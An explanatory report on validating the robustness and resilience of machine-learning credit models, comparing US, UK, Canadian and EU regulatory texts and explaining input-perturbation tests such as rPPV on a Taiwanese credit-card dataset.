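# Validating the robustness and resilience of machine-learning models in regulated industries

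## What model validation is and what robustness, resilience and recovery mean

Model validation is independent checking of whether a model works as intended and what its limits are, both before it goes into use and while it is in use. Banks, insurers, trading firms and makers of medical devices validate their models because they base decisions on them, and a wrong output can cost money or hurt someone. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which currently applies to large American banks, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. An estimate might be the chance that a borrower will default, or the loss a trading book could suffer in a day.

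*A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (2025) gives two narrower meanings of validation. In classical statistics, a model is valid if its parameters are stable and unlikely to be the product of chance. In machine learning, it is valid if it keeps performing well on new, independent data from the population of interest. A bank's validator (someone who checks a model and did not build it) needs to know whether the model meets both definitions, whether it suits the job the bank gives it, and what happens when the data stop resembling that population.

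### A credit-default model

For example, a public dataset covers 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan. For each month from April to September 2005, it lists how late the client paid, the size of the bill and the amount paid. It also shows whether the client defaulted. A model trained on this data takes a client's payment history and returns a probability of default.

Developers split such data into training data, which they use to fit the model, and test data, which they hold back to measure its performance. *Example TaiwanCredit HighCode*, a worked notebook on these clients, sets aside a fifth of them for testing. The usual score is the AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen client who defaulted a higher risk than a randomly chosen client who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. When *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*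 (2024) compared several kinds of model on the 18 payment variables, most scored between 0.770 and 0.776 on the test data, meaning that they ranked the defaulter as riskier in roughly 77 of every 100 such pairs.

How closely anyone should examine this model depends on its materiality, meaning how much is at stake in its use. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies base materiality on the model's purpose and its exposure, which a bank can measure by, for instance, the size of the portfolio the model affects. The same model has low materiality if the card issuer uses its scores to decide who gets a reminder letter, but high materiality if the scores set every client's credit limit and feed the bank's capital calculation.

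Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Validators call it data drift when the inputs change, for example when a recession brings in many more clients who are already two months late on payments. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between input and outcome. If the government grants a payment holiday, for example, paying late no longer signals trouble. Distribution shift can measurably reduce performance even without a recession. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports on a neural network and a tree-based model that predicted which customers would leave a company. Performance fell by about 7% after a campaign changed how those customers behaved.

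### Who builds, who checks and who audits

Developers choose the data and the method. The business unit that uses the model, here the card-lending division, normally owns it and answers for its use and performance. Risk-control staff manage the independent validation and can restrict the model's use. Internal auditors check whether the validators worked competently and on time, and whether they had any reason to withhold their findings, but don't retest the model. This division of roles comes from the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. The 2026 text replaced that document but kept most of the division of roles.

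Both texts are based on "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. In 2011 the agencies wrote that it depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator lacks the right incentives if their bonus depends on the model's launch, lacks competence if they cannot follow the mathematics, and lacks influence if nobody has to respond to their report. The 2026 text is similar and lists the conditions as expertise, independence and organisational standing.

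In 2011 the agencies argued against leaving the checking to the people who know a model best, mostly because of the incentives of the model's users. A lending manager complains when a model turns away good customers, but has little reason to complain when it makes the division's results look better than they are, and may conclude from those results that the model is sound. In calm years, when few borrowers default, nothing in the figures corrects this impression. The agencies offered no measurements to support their argument, though it is hard to see what would make it false in a firm that pays people for volume.

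Independence also has a drawback, because an outsider knows less about the data than the developer does. The Federal Reserve and OCC therefore accepted that developers and users may do some validation work best, provided an independent party reviews it critically and adds its own tests. They described independence as a way to align incentives, "not an end in itself", and proposed judging it by results. One sign that validators have influence is a record of models that the bank changed after validation. In 2026 the agencies went a little further and wrote that quality depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". Small banks without a separate validation department can cite that wording, but so can large banks that want to avoid the expense of one.

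### The three parts of validation

The work itself has three parts, and all three apply to the card model.

To assess conceptual soundness, validators examine the model's design. They check whether the variables make sense, whether the predicted risk rises when a client pays later, and whether Taiwanese clients of 2005 are a reasonable stand-in for the people the bank lends to now. A machine-learning model may have no theory to examine, because an algorithm found the pattern in the data. The Federal Reserve and its co-authors therefore accept that, for some models, measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models may be more practical than a review of theory.

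Outcomes analysis compares what the model predicted with what happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, in which validators compare forecasts with actual outcomes from a period not used to build the model. The agencies stressed in 2011 that a good score on held-out test data does not replace back-testing. Because defaults take time to appear, the agencies also wanted early-warning measures to use in the meantime for models with long horizons.

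Ongoing monitoring starts when the model goes live. Staff check that the inputs still arrive complete and correct, that nobody has altered the code without approval, and that customers and markets still fit the model's assumptions. They also track overrides, cases where a loan officer ignores or reverses the model's output. If officers override it often, or their overrides regularly improve the result, the model probably needs rebuilding.

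### Four questions about a model's behaviour

None of this specifies which tests to run. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024) give a more detailed scheme in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, drawing on their experience of managing model risk in banks. They divide outcomes analysis into four questions.

To find where a model is weak, validators split the test data into segments, such as by credit score or loan type, and look for segments where errors are concentrated. A credit-card model may perform well for clients with long credit histories but poorly for those with short ones.

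Validation also involves estimating how uncertain a model's outputs are. One method is split conformal prediction, which sets aside a second portion of data, measures the model's errors on it, and uses the size of those errors to put a range around each new prediction. The range will contain the true value with a chosen probability, say 90%, as long as new cases resemble the old ones.

The third question is how robust the model is, meaning how little its predictions or their accuracy change when the inputs change slightly. For example, raising a client's last bill by 2% should barely change the predicted risk. Validators make such controlled changes, called perturbations, and record how the output changes. The fourth question is about resilience, which Sudjianto and Zhang define as the model's ability to stay accurate when the population or the economy differs from the training data.

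Prakash, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, observe that the current literature often uses "robustness" more loosely, to cover shifting populations too. They doubt that any one model could be robust to every kind of shift. It is useful to keep the terms separate because a model can be unaffected by a 2% change in a bill and still fail in a recession, and because the remedies differ. Developers may fix sensitivity to noise by simplifying the model, whereas concept drift usually requires new data.

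In 2011 the agencies also classified sensitivity analysis, from which today's robustness tests developed, differently, placing it under conceptual soundness. This makes some sense because measuring how much a prediction changes when an input changes doesn't require knowing who defaulted. Validators can therefore run this kind of test before any loans have had time to default.

The four questions have spread partly through software. Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Diagnostics*, describe a free Python package with a test for each question and report that several financial institutions have adopted it. Largely the same people created the scheme and the tool. The evidence for the scheme is practitioners' experience, and none of these papers compares banks that use it with banks that do not.

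### How a good average hides a fragile model

Suppose the card model classifies 81% of test clients correctly. Its accuracy could be 94% on the easier 70% of clients and 50%, no better than a coin toss, on the hardest 30%. If the hard group then grows to half of the portfolio in a downturn, overall accuracy drops to 72%, even though accuracy within each group is unchanged.

The numbers are invented, but PiML's *Resilience* guide shows a similar pattern for a model trained on the Taiwanese clients. The test ranks clients by difficulty, and accuracy falls to around 0.5 when it keeps only the hardest clients, fewer than about 40% of the total. Some of that fall is built in, because the procedure finds the test clients whom a strong reference model predicted worst, then trains a second model to recognise clients like them. The characteristics of the difficult clients are more informative. When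 the toolbox picks out the 30% of clients on whom the card model does worst, the variable that most sets them apart is the most recent payment status, so a bank can monitor that variable. Its population stability index (PSI), which measures how far a variable's distribution differs between two samples, is around 0.55, which PiML treats as a significant change.

An ordinary test score cannot reveal such a weakness, because the test clients closely resemble the training clients. In the Taiwanese notebook, the energy distance between the two sets is 0.000232, where zero means the distributions are identical. The test data come from the same six months and the same economy as the training data, so the score measures how the model performs if nothing changes.

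The score also helps little in choosing between models. Several reached about 0.77 on the Taiwanese data, and models with similar scores can later behave differently. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) demonstrated this by training groups of models to score similarly on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data. It also warns against adding one unfamiliar test set and choosing the model that scores highest on it, since that score may be accidental too. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) recommends stress tests that each check a stated expectation about the model, such as similar performance across subgroups or on data shifted in a known way. Such tests have often exposed failures that ordinary test data missed.

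The AUC also misses some errors, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every predicted probability were halved, the AUC would not change, but a bank that sets money aside according to those probabilities would set aside half as much. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) found a milder version of this problem in real credit data. On loans from a later period, the AUC of three models was slightly higher than before, so a validator who looked only at the AUC would have passed them. But their Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, worsened by 0.047 to 0.049. The likely cause is a higher default rate in the later period, which would be enough to explain the result even if borrowers' behaviour had not changed in kind.

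### Two meanings of resilience

Operational-risk staff use "resilience" differently from model validators. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) defines operational risk as the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The Basel Committee, through which banking supervisors agree on international standards, covers resilience to such events separately. Its *Operational resilience* (2026) defines operational resilience as a bank's ability "to deliver critical operations through disruption". The bank should assume that disruptions will happen. Its board decides in advance how much disruption it will accept in severe but plausible scenarios (the tolerance for disruption), and its staff map the people, technology, information and facilities on which each critical operation depends. Recovery, in this sense, means getting the service back within that tolerance.

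A bank can do well on one kind of resilience and badly on the other. Suppose validators test the card model on clients from a recession year, find that its AUC falls only from 0.77 to 0.75, and pass it as resilient. Months later, the outside company that supplies the payment records goes offline on a Monday morning. The model is as accurate as when it passed, but it has no inputs, so card decisions stop. The board has classed these decisions as a critical operation and set a tolerance of four hours, but nobody has prepared a fallback (a simpler model, rule set or manual process that takes over), so decisions don't resume until Wednesday.

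In the opposite failure, the servers run without interruption and every application gets an answer within a second, but a payment holiday has made the answers wrong. Outage alarms won't detect this, and the lending division may not notice until borrowers default.

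## What regulators ask validators to test

A validator who wants to perturb the card model's inputs, or rehearse the loss of its payment records, usually has to ask people who would rather launch the model for time. They are more likely to agree when a regulator has put the test in writing. American regulators did so in 2011, in guidance known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, withdrew that guidance and issued SR 26-2, a much shorter text without most of those tests.

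### What the American regulators took out

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC asked developers to demonstrate that a model was "robust and stable". Developers were to test it with extreme values to find where it stopped being useful, and to check how its results affected any other model that used them as inputs.

The agencies also asked validators and developers to use sensitivity analysis where it suited the model, varying its parameters as well as its inputs and checking that the output stayed within an expected range. If a 2% rise in one bill lifted a client's predicted risk of default from 8% to 20%, for example, the agencies would have seen that as a sign of an unstable model. They also recommended changing several inputs at once, because a model may respond sensibly to a larger bill and to a late payment separately but behave strangely when the two occur together.

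Stress testing a model went further and covered a wide range of inputs and parameter values, including extreme ones. This differs from the better-known stress test in which a bank estimates its own losses in a recession, although both may use the same model. Management needed a plan for acting on the results, which could mean modifying the model, relying on it less, limiting its use or starting again with another approach. Once the model was live, staff were to repeat the checks periodically and watch for data approaching the edge of the range in which the model worked.

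Vendors may refuse to show the code of the models they sell, so the agencies suggested that banks rely more on sensitivity analysis and comparison with other models when validating them. They also wanted banks to have contingency plans in case a vendor stopped supplying or supporting a model.

In SR 26-2 the Federal Reserve and the other two agencies use none of these terms.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
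|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Developers show that the model is robust and stable; staff repeat the checks periodically | Absent |
| Sensitivity analysis | Small changes to inputs and parameters, singly and together | Absent |
| Stress testing of the model | Wide range of values, including extremes | Absent |
| Contingency plans for vendor models | Expected | Absent |
| Back-testing | Described at length | Given once, as an example |
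| Testing on a later period | Described under back-testing | Given as an example ("out-of-time testing") |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No fixed interval |

The agencies' 2026 text no longer mentions small perturbations or extreme values, but it does not ban testing them. It says testing "may include a range of activities", and one of its examples, comparing alternative assumptions, comes close to sensitivity analysis. The agencies kept more of resilience, in Sudjianto and Zhang's sense, than of robustness, since monitoring still covers changes in clients, products and market conditions. They also still say banks should consider what could affect several models at once, such as a shared source of data.

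The agencies also say little about recovery. They mention overlays (documented adjustments to a model's output that correct a known weakness), procedures for responding to problems that monitoring reveals, and how good documentation helps "continuity of operations". A bank could follow all of this and still have no plan for what to do when payment records fail to arrive.

The agencies' 2023 guidance on suppliers also covers vendor contingency plans, but it too is under revision. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*, the proposed replacement covers operational resilience planning and would not be enforceable. The agencies have extended the original comment deadline of 16 November 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

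In April, the OCC withdrew the 2011 guidance, its handbook booklet on model risk, and a 1997 bulletin on how examiners should review credit-scoring models (*Model Risk Management*, 2026). Examiners reviewing a model like the Taiwanese one therefore no longer have the booklet or the bulletin to work from.

### How far the guidance binds a bank

The two texts also differ in which banks they cover. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the letter that accompanied the old text, applied it "as appropriate" to every bank the Federal Reserve supervised. The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller ones only if they use many or complex models or do business outside ordinary community banking. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, gives the old threshold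 as $1 billion. That figure is not in the 2011 letter and probably comes from the FDIC's adoption of the guidance in 2017.

A bank above the new threshold can still disregard the guidance. The agencies wrote that it contains no enforceable standards and that failing to comply "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is worded more narrowly, so that non-compliance "alone" brings no criticism. A footnote in the guidance supports the narrower reading, because it still allows action over broken laws, or over "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk.

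Suppose an examiner finds that a bank with $50 billion in assets has never tested its card model on perturbed inputs. The examiner cannot criticise the bank for departing from SR 26-2, which doesn't mention the test anyway. They would have to argue that the bank manages its model risk badly enough to be unsafe. That argument might succeed after a large loss, but it is much harder to make beforehand, when the test would be most useful.

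SR 11-7 was also guidance without the force of law. According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners long treated it as binding. The change therefore mostly affects what examiners may do, and how much it matters will depend on how readily they use the footnote.

### Using a model before anyone has validated it

The agencies accept in SR 26-2 that a bank may have to use a model before validation is complete, for example because of "an urgent business need." The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them, and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. For example, a bank that took over another lender's card customers might score them with its own model at once, cap the credit limits the model can set, and check the results weekly until the validators finish.

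SR 11-7, issued in 2011, also allowed banks to use a model before validation when a lack of data or another limitation made the necessary work impractical, provided the bank documented the gap and compensated for it. Risk-control staff could also grant temporary exceptions, with safeguards such as a timeline for finishing the validation.

The new version has no timeline, and an urgent business need is a looser reason for an exception than missing data. When criminals find a new way to defraud a bank, a fraud model that is ready in three days with known flaws may do more good than a validated one that takes three months. But the business unit usually decides what is urgent, and the agencies themselves argued in 2011 that such a unit has little reason to question a model that makes the unit's results look good. A bank that wants to keep the exception from becoming permanent will have to set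 an end date itself.

### The argument over the lighter text

Supporters of the change mostly appeal to proportionality, the idea that validation should cost no more than the risk justifies. Davis Polk reports that many in the industry saw the 2011 guidance as too prescriptive yet unclear in important places. Orrick describes heavy spending on fixed validation cycles, documentation and organisational structures, and says community banks in particular faced stricter demands than the agencies had intended. Both firms advise banks, so they hear more from people who paid for validation than from people harmed by bad models. Neither SR 26-2 nor Orrick's account gives a figure for the cost.

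Leaving a good model unused is also a risk. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* presents SR 11-7 as a defence against bad models and contrasts it with SR 26-2, which recognises the risk of not using models. If validation takes a year, the bank spends that year lending with an older model that may be worse.

Much of the complaint, though, is about how examiners applied the old guidance. The agencies wrote in 2011 that a community bank with a few simple models might need to do far less than a large bank, and that even the annual review could consist of confirming that earlier validation work still held. Making the guidance unenforceable addresses that complaint. It is less clear why the agencies also had to remove sensitivity analysis, which they had recommended only "where appropriate".

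One possible reason is that examiners turn examples into checklists. The agencies make this argument about their 2023 guidance on suppliers, reporting that some institutions read it as prescriptive and applied it with the same intensity to every supplier. Institutions could easily treat a named test the same way, and a bank might run a sensitivity analysis on a model that decides who gets a reminder letter because staff are afraid to skip a listed test.

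Removing the names makes it harder for validators to get time for testing. Before April, a validator who wanted two more weeks to perturb the inputs could show the lending division the passage that recommended the test. Now the validator has to persuade the division on the merits. That is least likely to work in banks where validators have little influence, and those banks most need the test. It is too early to know whether banks have cut back on this testing.

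Critics outside the banks worry more about enforcement. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the three agencies to rescind recent policies that curb examiners' powers. She argued that the policies would leave banks more exposed to cyber threats. They raise the threshold for supervisory criticism, and the same objection could be made to the corresponding clause in SR 26-2.

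### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 covers machine-learning models like the card model but excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and left banks to govern them through their general risk management. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must now sort out many of the hardest questions themselves. Harker (2026) is less worried, arguing in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools they can use.

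In April the agencies said they would issue a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI "in the near future". Such a request is a formal call for comments and creates no duties. The agencies' request was still only planned on 12 June, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA as *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and they do not appear to have issued it by the end of November 2026. The FDIC has published a separate request about how examiners inspect a bank's technology, which includes questions on AI threats.

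Examiners were already asking banks about "kill switches" and contingency plans in case AI systems fail, according to Reuters' sources. SR 26-2 does not mention contingency plans, so a bank that relied on it alone could be unprepared for these questions.

The OCC then went ahead alone and, on 4 November 2026, published a framework for examiners called *Super Intelligence* (2026), the term the US government now prefers for AI. The framework's sixteen components include one each for operational resilience, performance monitoring and testing. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* explains that banks should consider how they would detect, contain and recover from an AI failure while keeping critical operations going, and how they would suspend a system or reverse its actions. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds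 that validating a system once, before launch, may not be enough if its answers vary from one run to the next or its behaviour changes when a vendor updates it.

This framework creates no new expectations for banks either. The OCC considers it more applicable to generative and agentic systems and refers banks to SR 26-2 for other models, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). As a result, an examiner has more written material on recovery for a bank's AI customer-service agent than for the older kind of model that sets its customers' credit limits.

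### Britain and Canada

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, kept its guidance detailed. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, came out in May 2023 and took effect on 17 May 2024. It applies to British banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements.

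Under the statement's five principles, firms identify their models and classify them by risk; their boards govern model risk; developers build, test and document models to a set standard; independent validators challenge them; and firms limit the damage from models that fall short. The passages on testing resemble SR 11-7 more than SR 26-2. Developers test performance on past data from varied economic conditions and on plausible future scenarios in which the economy or the portfolio changes. The PRA expects this testing to include sensitivity analysis that establishes the limits within which the model performs acceptably. For the card model, that would mean finding how many clients could fall two months behind before its predictions became too poor to use.

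Under the fifth principle, firms restrict a model when validators find serious faults or when its performance breaches a threshold. Using an unvalidated model counts as an exception, which senior people must approve and which should be temporary. The PRA has kept this time limit, which the American agencies dropped.

The two regulators also treat rules differently. SR 26-2 excludes deterministic rule-based processes from its definition of a model, while the PRA asks firms to consider applying the relevant parts of SS1/23 to complex rule sets that materially affect decisions. The difference matters for recovery because a bank's fallback for the card model may well be a set of rules, such as declining anyone with two missed payments. A bank in the United States could therefore validate the card model thoroughly but never examine the rules that replace it when it fails.

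A supervisory statement sets out what the PRA expects and is not a rule. But each firm had to assess itself against the principles and plan how to close the gaps, and one named senior manager is accountable for the whole framework. The PRA can commission an outside review of a weak firm or raise the firm's capital requirement. Its separate policy on operational resilience covers restoring a service after an outage.

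Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of its Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The new version adds insurers to the deposit-taking institutions that the previous one covered. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning, and unlike SR 26-2, it does not exempt generative systems.

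In Guideline E-23, OSFI asks each institution to rate its models by risk and to scale the work to that rating, from design through independent review and monitoring to retirement. It leaves the choice of tests largely to the institution. Like the American guidance, E-23 relies on principles, but OSFI has not promised to withhold criticism from firms that ignore them. It can lower a firm's supervisory rating or demand changes. As in Britain, the main expectations about surviving disruption are in a separate document, in this case Guideline E-21.

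### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a law that also covers firms outside finance. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. These systems include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance, as well as the AI in many medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it into use under its own name, so a bank that builds its own card-scoring model is a provider.

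The Act requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside it or in its surroundings. Robustness therefore covers broken data feeds as well as small changes to inputs. Developers of systems that continue to learn in use must guard against feedback loops, in which a model's biased outputs become its later training data. The cybersecurity part specifically covers poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err, neither of which SR 11-7 or SR 26-2 mentions.

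Article 15 also covers recovery, stating that robustness may be achieved through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". These solutions are optional, so a provider could meet the requirement another way, but the clause treats a fallback as part of making the system robust. Bank supervisors usually leave fallbacks to the people who handle outages, which EU banks must plan for anyway under the Digital Operational Resilience Act.

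The Act sets no pass mark and lists no tests. Providers must declare a system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but they have to work out for themselves what level of robustness is "appropriate". The technical standards meant to help them have been slow to arrive. Validators can therefore cite a legal duty, but they have very little guidance on how large a perturbation to test.

The EU has also postponed these duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Stand-alone high-risk systems such as credit scoring were due to comply from 2 August 2026. Credit-scoring systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. After these dates, a provider that fails to comply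 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

### The texts compared

| Text | Who is bound | Tests named | Recovery named? | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (US, 2011; withdrawn April 2026) | Nobody in law; examiners applied it to banks of all sizes | Sensitivity analysis, stress testing of the model, back-testing, benchmarking | Contingency plans for vendor models | Supervisory criticism, in practice |
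| SR 26-2 (US, April 2026) | Nobody; aimed mainly at banks above $30 billion | Out-of-sample and out-of-time testing, back-testing, outlier analysis, benchmarking | No | No criticism for non-compliance alone; action possible over unlawful or unsafe practices |
| SS1/23 (UK, in force since May 2024) | Expectations for banks and large investment firms that use their own capital models | Tests on past conditions and future scenarios, sensitivity analysis, comparison with other models | Limits on failing models; outages fall under separate policy | Supervisory pressure, outside review or higher capital |
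| E-23 (Canada, from May 2027) | Expectations for federally regulated banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies | Choice left largely to the institution | Mainly in Guideline E-21 | Lower supervisory rating or demands for change |
| AI Act, Article 15 (EU, from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers of high-risk AI systems, by law | No set tests; must address faults, feedback loops, poisoned data and adversarial inputs | Yes, as an option: backup or fail-safe plans | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

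## Testing with small random changes to the inputs

None of these texts specifies how a validator should perturb the card model's inputs or how large the changes should be. The usual starting point is random noise. Medical researchers study robustness to this kind of change more than any other. In *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) sorted the robustness problems in 274 studies into eight kinds. Unintended changes to the inputs, such as measurement noise, accounted for 142 of the 526 combinations of medical speciality, data, model and problem they counted.

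### The procedure

Prakash and colleagues, who work in model risk at the American bank Wells Fargo, describe a test that comes down to four steps:

1. Choose a perturbation budget, the limit on how large a change may be.
2. Change each client's inputs at random K times within that budget.
3. Run the model on every changed copy.
4. Summarise how far the predictions moved.

With 6,000 test clients and K = 100, the model makes 600,000 extra predictions, which takes an ordinary computer minutes at most.

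For the summary, write ŷᵢ for the original prediction for client i and ŷᵢₖ for the prediction after the k-th change. The root perturbed prediction volatility (rPPV) of that client is the root mean square of the differences:

rPPVᵢ = √( Σₖ (ŷᵢₖ − ŷᵢ)² / K )

The average of this number over all n clients is the ArPPV:

ArPPV = Σᵢ rPPVᵢ / n

Suppose the card model gives a client a 0.20 chance of default, and three small changes to the inputs turn this into 0.22, 0.19 and 0.24. The differences are 0.02, −0.01 and 0.04. Their squares add up to 0.0021, a third of that is 0.0007, and the square root, about 0.026, is the client's rPPV. If two other clients have rPPVs of 0.004 and 0.060, the ArPPV is the average of the three, about 0.03.

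Squaring stops rises and falls from cancelling each other out and gives large movements more weight. A validator who cares most about the worst case can record the largest movement instead, here 0.04. Several such summaries mostly ranked the models in the same order when Prakash and colleagues tried them on the Taiwanese data.

The formula compares each new prediction with the old one and does not use the client's outcome. If this client later defaulted, the true value is 1, and the root mean square distance of the new predictions from it is about 0.78. Nearly all of that distance comes from the original error of 0.80, so it is a poor measure of stability.

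Comparing predictions with the true outcomes is still useful for measuring how much accuracy the model loses when noise is added. According to PiML's *Robustness* guide, the toolbox adds noise to the test data, computes a score such as the AUC, and repeats this ten times at each noise level. A validator should check both accuracy and the stability of individual predictions, because the AUC can hold steady while individual predictions rise and fall, which can harm some applicants.

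### What counts as small

For numeric variables, Prakash and colleagues express the budget as a percentage of each variable's standard deviation, which measures how widely its values spread. If bills have a standard deviation of NT$70,000 (New Taiwan dollars), a 5% budget gives noise with a standard deviation of NT$3,500, and nearly all changes are smaller than NT$10,500. A change close to that limit hardly matters for a bill of NT$300,000, but it could multiply a bill of NT$2,000 several times over.

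They call this raw noise, and it comes in two versions. In the independent version, each variable gets its own random change, so one month's bill may rise while the next month's falls. Real clients' bills usually move together. One client in the dataset had bills of NT$19,549 and NT$19,920 in neighbouring months, and independent noise can widen the difference between two such bills. The correlated version draws noise with the same correlations as the data, so the two bills tend to rise or fall together. The two versions produce similar data at small budgets but differ more as the budget grows.

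Adaptive noise solves the problem with the NT$2,000 bill. The validator divides each variable into bins, measures the spread of values in each bin, and adds less noise where clients' values are close together. Small bills are common and close together, so they change little, while the rare, very large bills can change a lot.

PiML can also add noise to a value's quantile, which is its rank in the data. Its guide gives an example with ten values: 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 40, 40 and 50. The last 3 has a quantile of 0.7. PiML adds noise of 0.12 to get 0.82, rounds that to the nearest available quantile, 0.8, and converts it back to a value of 40. Moving up in rank by about a tenth of the data therefore makes the value about 13 times as large.

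Raw noise would almost never change the 3 to 40. The ten values have a standard deviation of about 19, so a 5% budget would usually leave the 3 between 1 and 5. On the quantile scale, 40 is the next value up. PiML recommends quantiles for skewed data, where a standard deviation is hard to interpret, and for whole numbers, where raw noise produces impossible values such as 1.2. But if the variable were the number of days a payment was late, a good model should treat 3 and 40 very differently, and the quantile test would penalize it for doing so.

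Raw noise can also fail to change variables recorded as whole numbers. The dataset records payment status in whole steps from −2 to 8, roughly the number of months late. If its standard deviation is about 1, a 5% budget adds noise of about 0.05, and after rounding the status never changes. The test would then miss the most important variable. Prakash and colleagues avoided this by inflating the noise for such variables, so the noise added to payment status exceeds their nominal 5% budget. Commercial software can have a similar mismatch. H2O.ai's *Metrics* page warns that the actual size of the perturbation may differ from the size the user requested, so the tool charts the actual size for each variable.

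### Changing categories

Categorical inputs such as education or marital status have no standard deviation, and a small change to them is hard to define. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) do not change categorical inputs, arguing that changing someone's gender, for example, completely alters the meaning of the record.

PiML perturbs a categorical input by replacing a chosen share of its values with categories drawn at random in proportion to how common they are. If categories A, B and C make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the data and the validator redraws 30% of the values, about a third of the redrawn values keep their original category, so only about 20% of all values change. This method treats every change as equally small, and it can create combinations of values that no person in the data has.

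Prakash and colleagues instead measure how close two categories are by comparing their default rates. In the Taiwanese data, 23.5% of clients with a university education defaulted, compared with 25.6% of those with a high-school education and 7.7% of those listed under "others". Moving a client from university to high school therefore counts as a small change, and moving them to "others" as a large one. The budget limits the total distance, and the method only allows combinations of categories that occur in the training data. *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* (Zhang, Tran and Weng, 2025) uses a simpler rule for ordered categories, which makes a move less likely the further it goes along the order.

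Default rates are a crude measure of similarity. Married clients and those with "other" marital status default at almost the same rate (23.5% and 23.6%), but they may do so for different reasons. Prakash and colleagues accept that an expert might judge similarity better. They also advise against perturbing a categorical variable closely tied to a numeric one, because changing "winter" to "summer" makes no sense if the temperature stays at zero.

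### The Taiwanese clients

Prakash and colleagues trained three models on the card data: a linear model, boosted trees (which add up the outputs of many small decision trees) and a neural network. The boosted trees predicted best on the test data, but their AUC fell the most from the training data to the test data, by 0.035, compared with 0.027 for the network and 0.008 for the linear model. A large gap can mean that a model has memorised quirks of its training data, so the researchers wanted to know whether the boosted trees were also unstable.

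They made K = 100 changes to each client's data. The table shows the ArPPV with a 5% budget when they perturbed only the numeric variables.

| Model | Test AUC | Raw, correlated | Raw, independent | Adaptive, correlated | Adaptive, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.745 | 0.422 | 0.378 | 0.118 | 0.107 |
| Boosted trees | 0.778 | 0.521 | 0.456 | 0.159 | 0.152 |
| Neural network | 0.765 | 0.499 | 0.426 | 0.149 | 0.139 |

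These figures look too large. The paper defines the prediction as a probability, so 0.422 would mean that slight noise typically moved a client's predicted risk by 42 percentage points, in a dataset where only about 22% of clients default. That is hard to believe of a linear model. It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's later tests of single variables, in which the paper treats an rPPV above 0.1 as high.

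One possible explanation is that they measured changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of no default, which many such models calculate before converting the result to a probability. A shift of 0.42 in log-odds would take a client from 20% up to about 28% or down to about 14%, which is more plausible. The paper doesn't state the scale, so it isn't safe to read the table as percentage points. The order of the models is more reliable, though it could also change with the scale, because log-odds give more weight to movements among very safe clients. The same shift takes a client at 1% only to 1.5%, but takes one at 50% to 60%.

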